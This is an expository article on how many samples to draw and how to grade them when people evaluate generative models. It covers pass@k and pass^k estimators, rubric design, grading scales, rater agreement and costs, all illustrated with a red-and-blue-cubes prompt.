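# How many samples to draw, and when to stop, when people grade the output of generative models

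## What is drawn, graded and decided

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, video or other content in response to a written request. The process is partly random, so the same request usually produces different outputs if made twice, and one may be right while the other is wrong. To find out how well a model does a task, an evaluator therefore requests several outputs, has people grade them, and uses the grades to reach a verdict. The verdict depends on how many outputs the evaluator requested, who graded them and when the grading stopped.

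Published work often leaves these details out. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image models, 20 of which included grading by people. Of those 20, 18 gave the number of images graded, only four gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how much the graders agreed.

### One prompt, from request to verdict

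*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) reports that the model behind OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had more trouble than an earlier model, GLIDE, in giving each cube its own colour when asked for "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Image models have improved since. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that scores on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, colours and positions, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. Models still mix up colours in crowded scenes. One prompt in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) described three buildings, each with its own wall colour, lantern and balcony. The model Hunyuan 3.0 scored 25.5 out of 100 on it, partly because it gave one building the wrong colour.

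The evaluator first fixes the prompt, the exact wording that goes to the model, because rewording it after a bad image starts a different test. Rewording can change the results a lot. When Hu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite their very hard prompts for an image model, GPT-Image-2.5, the share of images that met every requirement rose from 14.9% to 33.0%.

The model then draws samples, each of which is one output for that prompt. Raters, the people who grade, compare each sample with a rubric, a set of written criteria. A rubric for the cubes might require exactly two cubes, the red one resting on the blue one, with no other colour on either. *CoBind* (2026) lists the usual ways to fail such a rubric: the model leaves an object out, swaps the colours, lets one colour spread over both objects, or reverses their positions. Raters will easily recognise these errors, but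 they may well disagree about a red that is closer to pink, or a cube that hovers slightly above the other.

The evaluator needs a pass rule to turn grades into a verdict, for instance "the model passes if at least one sample succeeds" or "if most samples succeed". The evaluator also needs a stopping rule for deciding whether to draw or grade another sample, and a sampling budget, which is a limit on samples, money or time. The simplest stopping rule is to stop after a number of samples fixed beforehand. Other rules depend on the results so far. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) proposes one for automated tests of language models that ends sampling once the estimate of a score is precise enough.

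Suppose the first ten images of the cubes receive these grades, in order: fail, fail, pass, fail, fail, fail, pass, fail, pass, fail. An evaluator who stops after two images reports that the model cannot do the task. Another, who stops at the first pass, reports after the third image that it can. A third grades all ten, requires a majority of passes, and records a failure. The images are the same and the raters made no mistakes, so the reports differ only because the evaluators used different rules for when to stop and what counts as success.

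### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Many image models work by diffusion, starting with random noise and removing it step by step until a picture remains. A number called the random seed determines the noise, and *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes varying the seed as the way to get many images from one fixed prompt. The choice of seed can greatly affect accuracy. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds* (2024), Li, Le and colleagues asked an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, for two of some object in various settings. One seed gave 14 correct images out of 16, and another gave 3. Those two seeds were picked as illustrations, but accuracy still ranged from 28.3% to 41.0% in a broader comparison of five seeds on prompts for four objects.

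If the same seed is used for every prompt, the result reflects the luck of that seed as well as the model. How far that luck carries over from prompt to prompt probably depends on the rubric. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) found very little correlation across prompts between the starting noise and a predicted human preference score, whereas the seeds that Li and colleagues studied affected where objects appeared in the picture, and therefore whether the number of objects was correct.

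A language model produces text in small pieces, computing a probability for each possible next piece and drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely choice. *AtelierEval* (2026) describes sampling at temperature zero as nearly deterministic. The phrase "default settings" does not specify a temperature, because defaults differ between models. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) left four language models at their defaults, which were 1.0 for three of them and 0.15 for the fourth. Evaluators cannot always set the temperature, as Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found with OpenAI's o4-mini in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*. *T2T-VICL* (2025) drew ten outputs per query from Google's Gemini because closed models can answer identical calls differently.

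For a fixed prompt and fixed settings, the success probability p is the chance that one sample meets the rubric. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it this way for image prompts in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, and Zhou, Wen and colleagues do the same for programming problems, treating repeated runs as independent draws with the same p. That assumption fails if the company that hosts the model reuses stored answers or changes the model during the test.

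An evaluator has to estimate p from a count of successes, such as three out of ten. The value of p also changes with the settings. When Wang and colleagues raised the guidance scale, which controls how strongly an image model follows the prompt, the model solved more prompts reliably, but there were also more prompts on which all 256 samples failed.

### Can it ever, how often, and is it better?

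An evaluator may want to know whether the model can ever draw the cubes. One genuine success answers that, so the natural design spends many samples on one prompt and stops when something works. The chance that k independent samples contain at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

and researchers call the average of this quantity over a set of prompts pass@k. With p = 0.3, four samples contain a success 76% of the time and ten samples 97% of the time. Pilditch treats even a single success in k attempts as evidence of a different capability from consistent failure, which is why rare successes matter so much in safety testing. Failures are harder to read. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses eight samples per question to test whether a correct line of reasoning exists anywhere in a language model's range of outputs, but a model with p = 0.05 fails all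 eight about two times in three.

Someone who plans to use the model will care more about how often it succeeds. The evaluator then has to estimate p itself, or its average over many prompts, and cannot simply stop at the first good image. A high average can hide unreliable behaviour. *LOGIGEN* (2026) tested a language model on simulated retail tasks. The model completed 81.6% of them on a single attempt, but 56.1% on every one of four attempts.

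To judge whether one model is better than another, raters need to compare them on the same prompts, but nobody has to estimate p. *T-DIG* (2026) showed paid raters two sets of four images side by side, in random order, and had them score each set from 1 to 10. Otani and colleagues point out that comparisons are usually easier for raters and more consistent. However, an image can win because it is good or because the other is poor. Raters also need a criterion, since the preferred model can depend on it. In the DALL·E 2 work, raters slightly preferred GLIDE for realism but strongly preferred DALL·E 2 for variety.

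One model can have a higher average success rate per sample than another but a lower average chance of succeeding at least once in several samples. Suppose model A always succeeds on one prompt and never on another, while model B succeeds with probability p = 0.3 on both. With one sample per prompt, A averages 50% and B 30%. With ten, the average chance of at least one success is still 50% for A but 97% for B. This reversal comes from averaging over prompts. On a single prompt, the model with the higher p stays ahead however many samples are drawn.

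Wang and colleagues compared five fast image models with their slower teacher models on four benchmarks, using automatic graders. Every fast model scored higher than its teacher at one sample per prompt, but the teacher overtook it within 256 samples in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Automatic graders sometimes pass bad images, and these errors accumulate over more samples, but Wang and colleagues report that their results held in a check designed to remove this effect.

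### Luck, precision and agreement

Sampling variance is the variation in a result that comes from which samples happen to be drawn. If p = 0.3 and many evaluators each draw four images of the cubes, about a quarter of them will see no successes and about a third will see two or more. The typical error in the observed success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n samples, which is 0.23 for four samples and 0.11 for sixteen, so quadrupling the number of samples halves the error. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) applied the same arithmetic to a benchmark score and estimated that drawing four images per prompt instead of one would cut the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.6.

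An average over many prompts varies much less than a verdict on one. *Images Talk Back* (2026) used six seeds for each of GenEval's 553 prompts and reports a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.003 in the overall score. That figure doesn't show how much the results vary for any single prompt.

A confidence interval expresses the remaining uncertainty as a range. If the whole test were repeated many times, the procedure for calculating a 95% interval would capture the true value at least about 95% of the time. Three successes in ten give an interval for p of roughly 7% to 65%, and thirty in a hundred give 21% to 40%. An interval accounts only for the kinds of chance variation included in its calculation. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) asked 30 raters to tell photographs of faces from generated ones. For one model, the raters were wrong 27.6% of the time, with an interval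 of 22.9% to 32.4%. *HYPE* calculated this interval by repeatedly resampling the raters, so it describes how the result might have varied with a different group of raters.

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used 99 programming problems and estimated that their study could not detect an effect of prompt wording smaller than about 5 percentage points with 80% power. If the wording had made a real difference of 3 points, they would quite likely have missed it. Human grading has the same limit. When *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) cut its prompt set drastically, the ratings no longer separated two Google models, Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5.

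Raters bring in luck of their own, and a raw percentage of agreement flatters them. Suppose two raters each grade 100 images of the cubes, each passes 10, and they agree on 90 of the images. Two people handing out grades at random in those proportions would already agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, asks how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

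A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is read the same way but allows any number of raters, missing grades and grading scales with more than two steps. Otani and colleagues had raters judge how well images matched their text. Alpha was 0.07 when the labels were vague and 0.26, still low, when each label had a specific description.

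### What a grade costs

Generating another image of the cubes may cost a few cents or less, but grading it takes a person's time. Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 per rating, and the median rating took 18 seconds. With three raters, each image takes 15 cents and nearly a minute of work to grade. Their largest test, with 16,044 ratings, works out at about $800 before platform fees and about 80 hours of labour. Zhou, Gordon and colleagues spent $60 to evaluate a single model, with 30 people working for ten minutes each. An evaluator can therefore easily have a thousand images but only enough money to grade fifty, in which case the rule for when to stop grading matters most.

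Automatic graders can replace some human ratings. Hu and colleagues, who consider human ratings too expensive, found that a model's answers to easy yes-or-no questions about an image matched human answers 94.7% of the time. But errors can be much more common in the cases that decide a verdict. *EPIC* (2026) rechecked 90 images that GenEval's automatic grader had failed on colour prompts and judged that 75 met the request.

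Generating samples is sometimes more expensive than grading them. Some tests have a language model carry out long tasks with software tools, and Pilditch notes that a single such task can cost hundreds of dollars in computing. In these tests, the evaluator has reason to economise on samples before raters, and may be able to afford several raters per sample.

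## Turning a judgement into a score

Most people can tell at a glance whether an image of the cubes looks right, but two people may disagree about the same image. To count successes, an evaluator therefore has to list the criteria an image must meet, choose a scale for grading them, set a threshold between success and failure, and write rules for images close to that threshold. Any of these choices can change whether the same image counts as a success or a failure.

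### Splitting the request into criteria

A rater can give one overall grade, using what *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls a holistic rubric, or grade several criteria separately, using an analytic rubric. Separate grades make it harder for one striking feature to influence the whole verdict, and they let the evaluator check which criteria raters agree on. They also record why an output failed. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people judged only whether each image matched its prompt, so the researchers had to go back and inspect the worst images to find out what had gone wrong. Nearly all the errors involved a wrong relation between two objects or a reversal of their roles, such as a tiger chasing a rabbit when the prompt described the opposite.

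Divided into separate criteria, the rubric for the cubes might read:

1. The image shows exactly two cubes.
2. One cube is red on every visible face.
3. The other cube is blue on every visible face.
4. The red cube rests on top of the blue cube.

Each criterion should contain everything a rater needs to apply it. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) had a language model write their rubrics. They told it to state the expected number of objects in the criterion instead of referring to "the correct number". They wanted criteria specific enough for independent graders to agree at least 75% of the time.

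Negatively worded criteria can cause grading mistakes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested automatic graders on a criterion that required a medical answer to ask the user no follow-up questions. One test answer consisted entirely of follow-up questions. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that this answer failed, but then recorded the criterion as met. People probably make the same mistake, so "exactly two cubes" is a safer criterion than "no third cube".

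Many rubrics give each criterion a weight and add up the results. Abdoli and colleagues used eight criteria, worth 54 points in total, for an image of a mailbox shaped like a car. The model FLUX.2 drew a mailbox that didn't resemble a car, which cost it 10 points, but it met the other seven criteria and earned 44. The automatic grader then deducted 17 points for broken geometry, unrequested objects and garbled lettering. The final score was

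(44 − 17) / 54 = 50%.

Abdoli and colleagues designed their rubrics so that no fact would count twice. Yet the grader accepted that the mailbox sign showed exactly the right address and also deducted 6 points for garbled, incomplete or illegible characters on it. Without that deduction, the image would have scored 61%.

A weighted sum also lets an image make up for an essential failure. If the four criteria for the cubes carry equal weight, an image with the colours swapped meets the first three and scores 75%, although it contains the mistake that the prompt tests for. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI systems that research a question online and write a report, addresses part of this problem by giving mandatory criteria a weight of 4 or 5 and optional ones at most 3. But the total is still a weighted sum, and according to the paper, a score of 60%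 could mean either a dangerous gap in the core requirements or a lack of polish. All four criteria for the cubes are essential, so the evaluator should count an image as a success only if it meets every one.

### Scales, thresholds and borderline cases

Raters can grade a criterion yes or no, on a scale with three or more ordered levels, or by choosing among unordered categories. Rao and Callison-Burch also let graders answer that they cannot assess a criterion, which is better than forcing them to guess, for example about a cube outside the frame. The evaluator then has to decide whether to count such an answer as a failure, give it partial credit or leave it out of the score.

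Suppose the model produces two awkward images of the cubes. In image A, both colours are right, but a thin strip of background shows between the cubes, so the red one seems to float. One rater thinks that "on top of" covers this case, while another wants the cubes to touch. In image B, the red cube sits firmly on the blue one, but the top of the blue cube has a purple tint. The first rater takes the tint for reflected light, and the second suspects that red has leaked onto the wrong object. They might grade the images like this:

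| Image and rater | Yes/no | Three levels | 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first rater | yes | partly | 5 |
| A, second rater | no | partly | 3 |
| B, first rater | yes | fully | 7 |
| B, second rater | yes | partly | 5 |

When the scale changes from yes/no to three levels, the raters stop disagreeing about image A and start disagreeing about image B. Whether a coarser scale brings more agreement therefore depends on how many images lie near each boundary.

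The threshold has a similar effect. If an image needs at least 5 out of 7 to pass, the raters split over image A. If it needs 6, both raters fail image A and they split over image B. A threshold can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose every image from one model scores 4, while half of a second model's images score 7 and the other half score 1. Both models average 4. Half of the second model's images pass whether the threshold is 4 or 5, but the first model's images all pass at 4 and all fail at 5.

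For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs that language models had written for competition problems. Thirteen judges, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect. Their instructions were to mark a proof correct if it would earn at least 5 points on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7.

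That threshold alone would have left many cases undecided, so the instructions described typical ones. A proof loses one point for a small calculation error that is easy to fix, and one for a missed special case that is easy to prove. It fails if it generalizes from examples without proof, or if it calls a step trivial when the step isn't obvious. The models were told not to skip steps, so judges were to assume that a model that skipped one couldn't derive it.

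The evaluator can write similar rules for the cubes:

- A cube counts as red if someone who hadn't read the prompt would call it red, rather than pink or orange.
- A tint from the neighbouring cube is acceptable if the face still looks blue overall.
- Any visible gap between the cubes fails the fourth criterion.

Another evaluator could reasonably accept small gaps, but all raters need to follow the same rule. Specific written descriptions make that more likely, as Otani and colleagues found.

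Evaluators run a pilot because it's hard to foresee every awkward case. Several people independently grade a set of practice images, compare the verdicts where they differ, and rewrite the unclear rules. In the pilot for *The Open Proof Corpus*, four judges graded about 300 proofs, and two judges graded roughly 35% of these so that the team could compare their verdicts before revising the instructions.

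Over the whole project, two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Overall, 43% of the models' proofs were correct. If that share was the same among the proofs graded twice, judges would have agreed on about 51% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.8. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. That estimate assumes judges make mistakes independently. If two judges overlook the same subtle error in a proof, they agree, and the estimate doesn't count their mistake.

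Most of the remaining disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and clearer instructions can't prevent that. A judge who has missed an error has no reason to feel unsure, which may also explain why judges marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain but disagreed on nearly 10% of those that two of them graded. Disagreements about the cubes would probably be about what "red" or "on top of" means, because there is little in the image to overlook.

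### Is yes/no grading better?

*ResearchRubrics* seems to strongly support yes/no criteria. Sharma and colleagues collected 303 reports from three commercial research systems. Nine people and three language models judged whether each report fully satisfied, partly satisfied or failed each criterion. The study used macro F1 to measure how well the automatic verdicts matched the human ones. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the automatic grader was right when it gave that verdict with theเสhare of cases deserving the verdict that it found. Macro F1 is the average over all the verdicts, and 1 is a perfect match. Scores were between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two, a rise of about 0.2.

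Part of that rise is arithmetic. Sharma and colleagues produced the two-level verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This removes every disagreement between those two levels and cannot create a new one, so raw agreement never falls. The macro F1 expected by chance also rises. A grader that assigned verdicts at random, in the same proportions as the human graders, would have an expected macro F1 of about one third with three levels and one half with two, a rise of 17 points with no improvement in judgement.

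Correcting the averages for chance, as kappa does, gives about 0.32 with three levels and 0.46 with two. Some improvement remains, but it still comes from merging verdicts. Graders asked a yes/no question might put the boundary somewhere else and pass some of the reports they would otherwise have called partly satisfactory.

Merging the levels lowered every system's score but left the ranking unchanged. Google's system fell from 67.7% to 61.5%, OpenAI's from 66.4% to 59.7%, and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the systems any better, but three systems are weak evidence for that. Merging also discarded a lot of detail. Since a partly satisfied criterion earned half its weight, the falls imply that such criteria carried roughly 12% to 16% of the available points.

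Exact-match rates can make longer scales look worse than they are. Rao and Callison-Burch had a language model grade 100 artificial chatbot conversations and compared its grades with reference labels. On factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, the model matched the label 87% of the time. On four criteria with ordered levels, it matched only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. One of the four, naturalness, had a kappa of 0.72 with credit for near misses, higher than the 0.64 for factual accuracy. The two kappas are not strictly comparable, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn against inferring reliability from the type of criterion.

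*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people graded text more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or yes/no ones. In the paper's own experiment, twelve graduate students graded 150 pieces of text on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Every student used all three scales, in random order, and could give fractions.

The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which compares differences between items with differences between graders and is close to 1 when graders give nearly the same numbers. The average of all twelve students had a reliability of 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 on the three scales, but averaging over so many people makes almost any scale look reliable. For a single student, the same formulas give about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63.

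The scale made more difference when Li and colleagues compared the students' average with that of six language models. Agreement was 0.853 on the scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. The best scale varied with the task. Agreement was highest on 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, and on 0 to 10 for grading answers to open questions. Students could give fractions, so the scale of 0 to 5 allowed distinctions as fine as the scale of 0 to 100. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers, not the number of levels, and it didn't include a yes/no scale.

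Fu and colleagues compared yes/no grades with a longer scale for images. They tested DALL·E 3, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced, so their results are weak evidence about current image models, but the comparison of scales is still useful. They took 75 prompts from an earlier study of DALL·E 2, each describing two objects and one relation, such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit". They reworded 25 because of DALL·E 3's content policy and generated ten images for each prompt. In the yes/no task, people saw a prompt with all ten images and selected those that matched. In a second task, people rated the same 750 images one at a time on a scale of 1 to 7. The analysis covered 30 people in the first task and 42 in the second.

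With yes/no grading, more than 80% of people on average accepted the images for "on", "in" and "near". In the earlier study, the figures for DALL·E 2 were below 40%. The relations ranked in a very similar order on the scale of 1 to 7. Fu and colleagues therefore kept to yes/no grading for their later experiments, which also reduced the number of screens each person went through from 750 to 75.

So the scale didn't change their conclusion about which relations were hard for the model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the scale, because the graders and the way the images were shown also changed. It also didn't test the claim that DALL·E 3 had improved on DALL·E 2, because DALL·E 2 had only yes/no grades.

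The yes/no grades in this study also give each image more than two possible scores, because the share of 30 raters who accept it can take any of 31 values. But that share measures how many people accept the image, not how close it is to being correct. If all 30 raters reject an image because of a hairline gap between the cubes, it scores zero, just like an image of a green sphere. Measuring whether a model is close to success requires a scale that separates the two.

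Evaluators who have the extra time may do best to collect grades on several levels and fix a threshold beforehand. They can merge the levels later, but they can't recover them if graders only answered yes or no.

### Partial credit for proofs

Olympiad juries have long graded proofs from 0 to 7. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, describe a 4 as substantial progress, a 5 as a proof with one small flaw, a 6 as one with negligible issues and a 7 as perfect. But when they had people grade 90 proofs by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, they used only four levels, because they expected graders to be less consistent and take much longer on the full scale.

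A grade on one of these scales doesn't always match a single grade on another. The third of the four levels, "almost correct", covers proofs that omit one substantial part and corresponds to 4 or 5 points out of 7. *The Open Proof Corpus* sets its threshold for a correct proof between those two scores, so some "almost correct" proofs would pass and others would fail. Mahdavi and colleagues convert every "almost correct" grade to a 5 for their analysis, which would put all of these proofs above the threshold.

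Partial credit is hard to assign because the grader has to judge work that isn't there. A grader can reject a complete proof after finding one serious error, but to grade an unfinished proof they must work out whether the approach could succeed and how much of the difficult work remains. Knowing another solution may not help with either judgement.

Mahdavi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade competition proofs from 0 to 7 and compared its grades with human ones. On one set, the model came within one point of the human grade only 32% of the time. Always giving the most common grade would have done so 56% of the time. The model was too generous to weak and unfinished proofs, but it would have done well if it only had to separate proofs worth at least 5 points from the rest.

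The model's grades improved when Mahdavi and colleagues gave it correct solutions for comparison. The model first finds the known solutions most similar to the proof. It then breaks one of them into its main steps, divides the seven points among those steps, and grades the proof against them.

A finer scale doesn't always add useful information, though. Dekoninck and colleagues had the model o4-mini choose the best of several proofs for the same problem, either by marking each proof correct or incorrect or by scoring each from 0 to 7. Both methods stopped improving after about five proofs. Comparing the proofs in pairs worked about 10% better than either.

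### Agreement is not validity

Raters can agree closely and still give grades that lack validity, meaning they don't measure what the evaluator wants to know. For example, if the raters all view the cubes as small thumbnails, they may all miss a gap that would bother anyone who used the image at full size.

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, checking a model's final answer was easy and left little room for disagreement, but it was a poor guide to whether the model could prove its result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about equally well on final answers. When judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

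Han and Kim tested whether a clearer rubric brings graders closer to the right verdict or only closer to each other. Five language models from three companies judged three collections of text that people had already graded. Han and Kim split each rubric into small clauses and found those on which the judges disagreed most. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote these clauses without seeing any human grades.

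On a collection of news summaries, the clearer rubric made the judges agree more with each other, but not detectably more with human experts. Their agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). The study measured their agreement with the experts by how similarly the two groups ranked the summaries, with 1 meaning identical rankings. That measure changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021).

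The choice of clauses mattered, because consensus barely changed when Han and Kim rewrote the same number of other clauses. After these edits, the judges were slightly closer to the experts than after the edits to the disputed clauses, though that difference could be due to chance.

On the other two collections, medical conversations and everyday dialogue, no change met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. They caution that they didn't test whether the rubrics were equivalent, so a small gain or loss in agreement with people remains possible.

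Rewriting an ambiguous clause can commit every judge to the wrong reading. Suppose raters disagree about whether a red cube that overhangs the edge of a blue one is "on top of" it. A new rule that the cubes must line up exactly would settle the disagreement, but it would fail images that the person who wrote the prompt would accept. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then consulting the original instructions or a small set of human grades to decide what the clauses should mean. Their experiment used only automatic judges, but human raters run the same risk when they settle a dispute without asking what the results are for.

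Someone who knows what a criterion is intended to mean can also make its wording clearer. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to criteria raised the match between automatic and human verdicts by 1 to 3 points when verdicts had two levels. When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, the match fell by about 20 points. Rewriting alone may not have caused the drop, since Han and Kim detected no change when they had a model rewrite a whole rubric but forbade it to add requirements.

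### Changing the rubric after seeing the outputs

In the earlier example, three of ten images of the cubes passed, so the model failed under a rule that required a majority. Suppose the only fault in three of the failed images was a thin gap between the cubes. If the evaluator now decides that the gap is acceptable, six images pass and so does the model. That may well be the better reading of the prompt, but the evaluator chose it knowing that it would change the verdict.

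Evaluators sometimes need to see outputs before they can write good criteria. Abdoli and colleagues showed their rubric-writing model each image before it wrote the criteria, so it could name the particular object that might be duplicated or distorted instead of describing it vaguely. As precautions, they hid from this model which system had made the image and used a different model to give the verdicts.

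Even so, the method can treat systems unequally. The requirements taken from the prompt were meant to be the same for every system, but the list of possible errors varied with the image. Each error the grader found lowered the score, and the formula adjusted only for the points available from the requirements. An image with a longer list of possible errors could therefore lose more points.

The rules can also change while grading is under way. *The Open Proof Corpus* kept improving its instructions after the pilot when a disagreement exposed an ambiguity. After several hundred proofs, it also began showing judges a summary of possible errors written by o4-mini, which the judges said made them faster and more accurate. To check for bias, it compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change. It found no significant difference, although such a test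 can miss a small shift. It left the summaries out when o4-mini was choosing which proofs to submit, since the model might otherwise have influenced both the choice and the grade.

Han and Kim used 20% of their material to find and rewrite unclear clauses, froze the rubrics, and then graded the remaining 80%. An evaluator can do the same with the cubes by generating a separate batch of images for the pilot and leaving them out of the final count. If an unforeseen problem still appears in the test images, the evaluator can grade all of them under both the frozen rubric and a revised one, and report both scores.

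## Rules that turn several graded samples into a verdict

Evaluators mostly use four pass rules, and these can lead to opposite verdicts on the same list of grades.

### Four rules for the same ten images

Suppose an evaluator draws k independent samples for a prompt with success probability p.

- At least one succeeds. As before, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. It tells the evaluator whether someone who can ask k times is likely to get a usable output.
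- All k succeed. The chance is p^k. It tells the evaluator whether someone can rely on the model k times in a row.
- A majority succeeds. This tells the evaluator whether success is the usual outcome.
- The average rate. The evaluator divides the number of successes by k, which estimates p, the chance that a single request works. To get a pass or a failure, the evaluator also has to set a threshold, such as 80%.

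The table compares a model that draws the red and blue cubes correctly 30% of the time to one that does so 90% of the time, with ten images from each.

| Pass rule | p = 0.3 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten | passes 97% of the time | passes almost always |
| All ten | passes about 6 times in a million | passes 35% of the time |
| Majority (six or more) | passes 5% of the time | passes 99.8% of the time |
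| Average rate | 30% on average | 90% on average |

If each image succeeds with probability p, a model has an even chance of passing at p = 0.07 when at least one of ten images must succeed, and at p = 0.93 when all ten must.

Extra samples make it easier to pass when one success is enough and harder when every sample must succeed. A result under either rule therefore means little without the number of samples. If each sample has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 34% in four samples, 65% in ten and 85% in eighteen. The expected average success rate stays the same as samples are added, and the estimate becomes more precise. Under the majority rule, an even number of samples can produce a tie. With ten samples and a 50% chance of success on each, this happens about a quarter of the time, so the evaluator should decide beforehand how to treat ties or draw an odd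 number.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks for language models, introduced pass^k, which requires all k attempts at a task to succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one. It used the stricter rule because customer service needs consistency.

The rules can give different scores after just two attempts. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, since superseded, solved six of 48 mathematics problems in each of two runs. It solved eight in at least one run, so it must have solved four in both. Its score is 13% on average, 17% if either run counts and 8% if both must succeed. The two runs used different software around the model, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

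Each sample must be a complete, independent output. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) criticise evaluations that apply the pass@k formula to the individual tests a single program passes. For k = 5, a program that passes four of its ten tests then scores 0.976, and one that passes two of five scores 1.000, although neither program works. Treating the four criteria for the cubes as four samples would be the same mistake. When Jiang and colleagues tried a coding system on five real software tasks, it passed 80% of the tests on average but fully solved only one task.

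### Estimating the chance of at least one success

The usual way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. They drew 200 programs per problem, ran automatic tests on each, and used the results to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100. It would have been simpler to draw only k programs per problem and count the problems with at least one correct program, but Chen and colleagues note that this count can vary a lot from one run to the next.

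If c of the n samples for a prompt succeed, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success.

Suppose two of ten images of the cubes succeed, and the evaluator wants to estimate the chance that at least one of five images succeeds. The ten images form C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these groups contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

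The estimate from groups is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the formula for known p gives a plug-in estimate of 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, which is too low on average. This method is equivalent to drawing five images from the ten and putting each one back before drawing the next, so the same failed image can appear several times, whereas five new images from the model would each be a fresh attempt.

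Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the bias runs the other way when every sample must succeed. The unbiased estimate for that rule is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n samples. With eight successes in ten samples and k = 5, it is 0.22, but the plug-in method gives 0.8^5 = 0.33. The plug-in method therefore makes a model look more reliable than it is.

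The number of samples n should be larger than k. If n equals k, there is only one group of k samples, so the estimate for each prompt can only be 0 or 1. If p = 0.2 and k = 5, the formulas in Milletarì and Kundu imply a typical error of 0.47 for a single prompt with five samples, 0.29 with ten and 0.19 with twenty. If n is smaller than k, the formula can't be used. If every sample for a prompt fails, the estimate is 0 for every k, however large n is, although the model might still succeed on the next attempt.

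To score a whole benchmark, the evaluator has to calculate the estimate for each prompt and then average the results. Putting the overall average rate into the plug-in formula can greatly overestimate the score. For the earlier model that always succeeds on one prompt and never on the other, the formula would give a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten samples, when the correct score is 50%.

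### Five prompts out of fourteen, or none

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave OpenAI's image generator 14 difficult prompts, chosen to expose suspected weaknesses, and got ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one image that fully satisfied the request, but no prompt produced ten such images. DALL-E 2 therefore passes more than a third of the prompts if one successful image is enough, and none if all ten must succeed.

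Marcus and colleagues also commented on individual images, so the other two rules can be tried on their results. Only one prompt, for a couple in formal evening wear caught in heavy rain without umbrellas, produced a majority of correct images, with six that clearly matched. OpenAI's policy didn't allow publication of realistic pictures of people, so the researchers repeated the request as an oil painting, and five of ten images were correct. Another attempt with nearly the same wording produced two correct images. Whether this prompt gets a majority therefore depends on which batch is counted.

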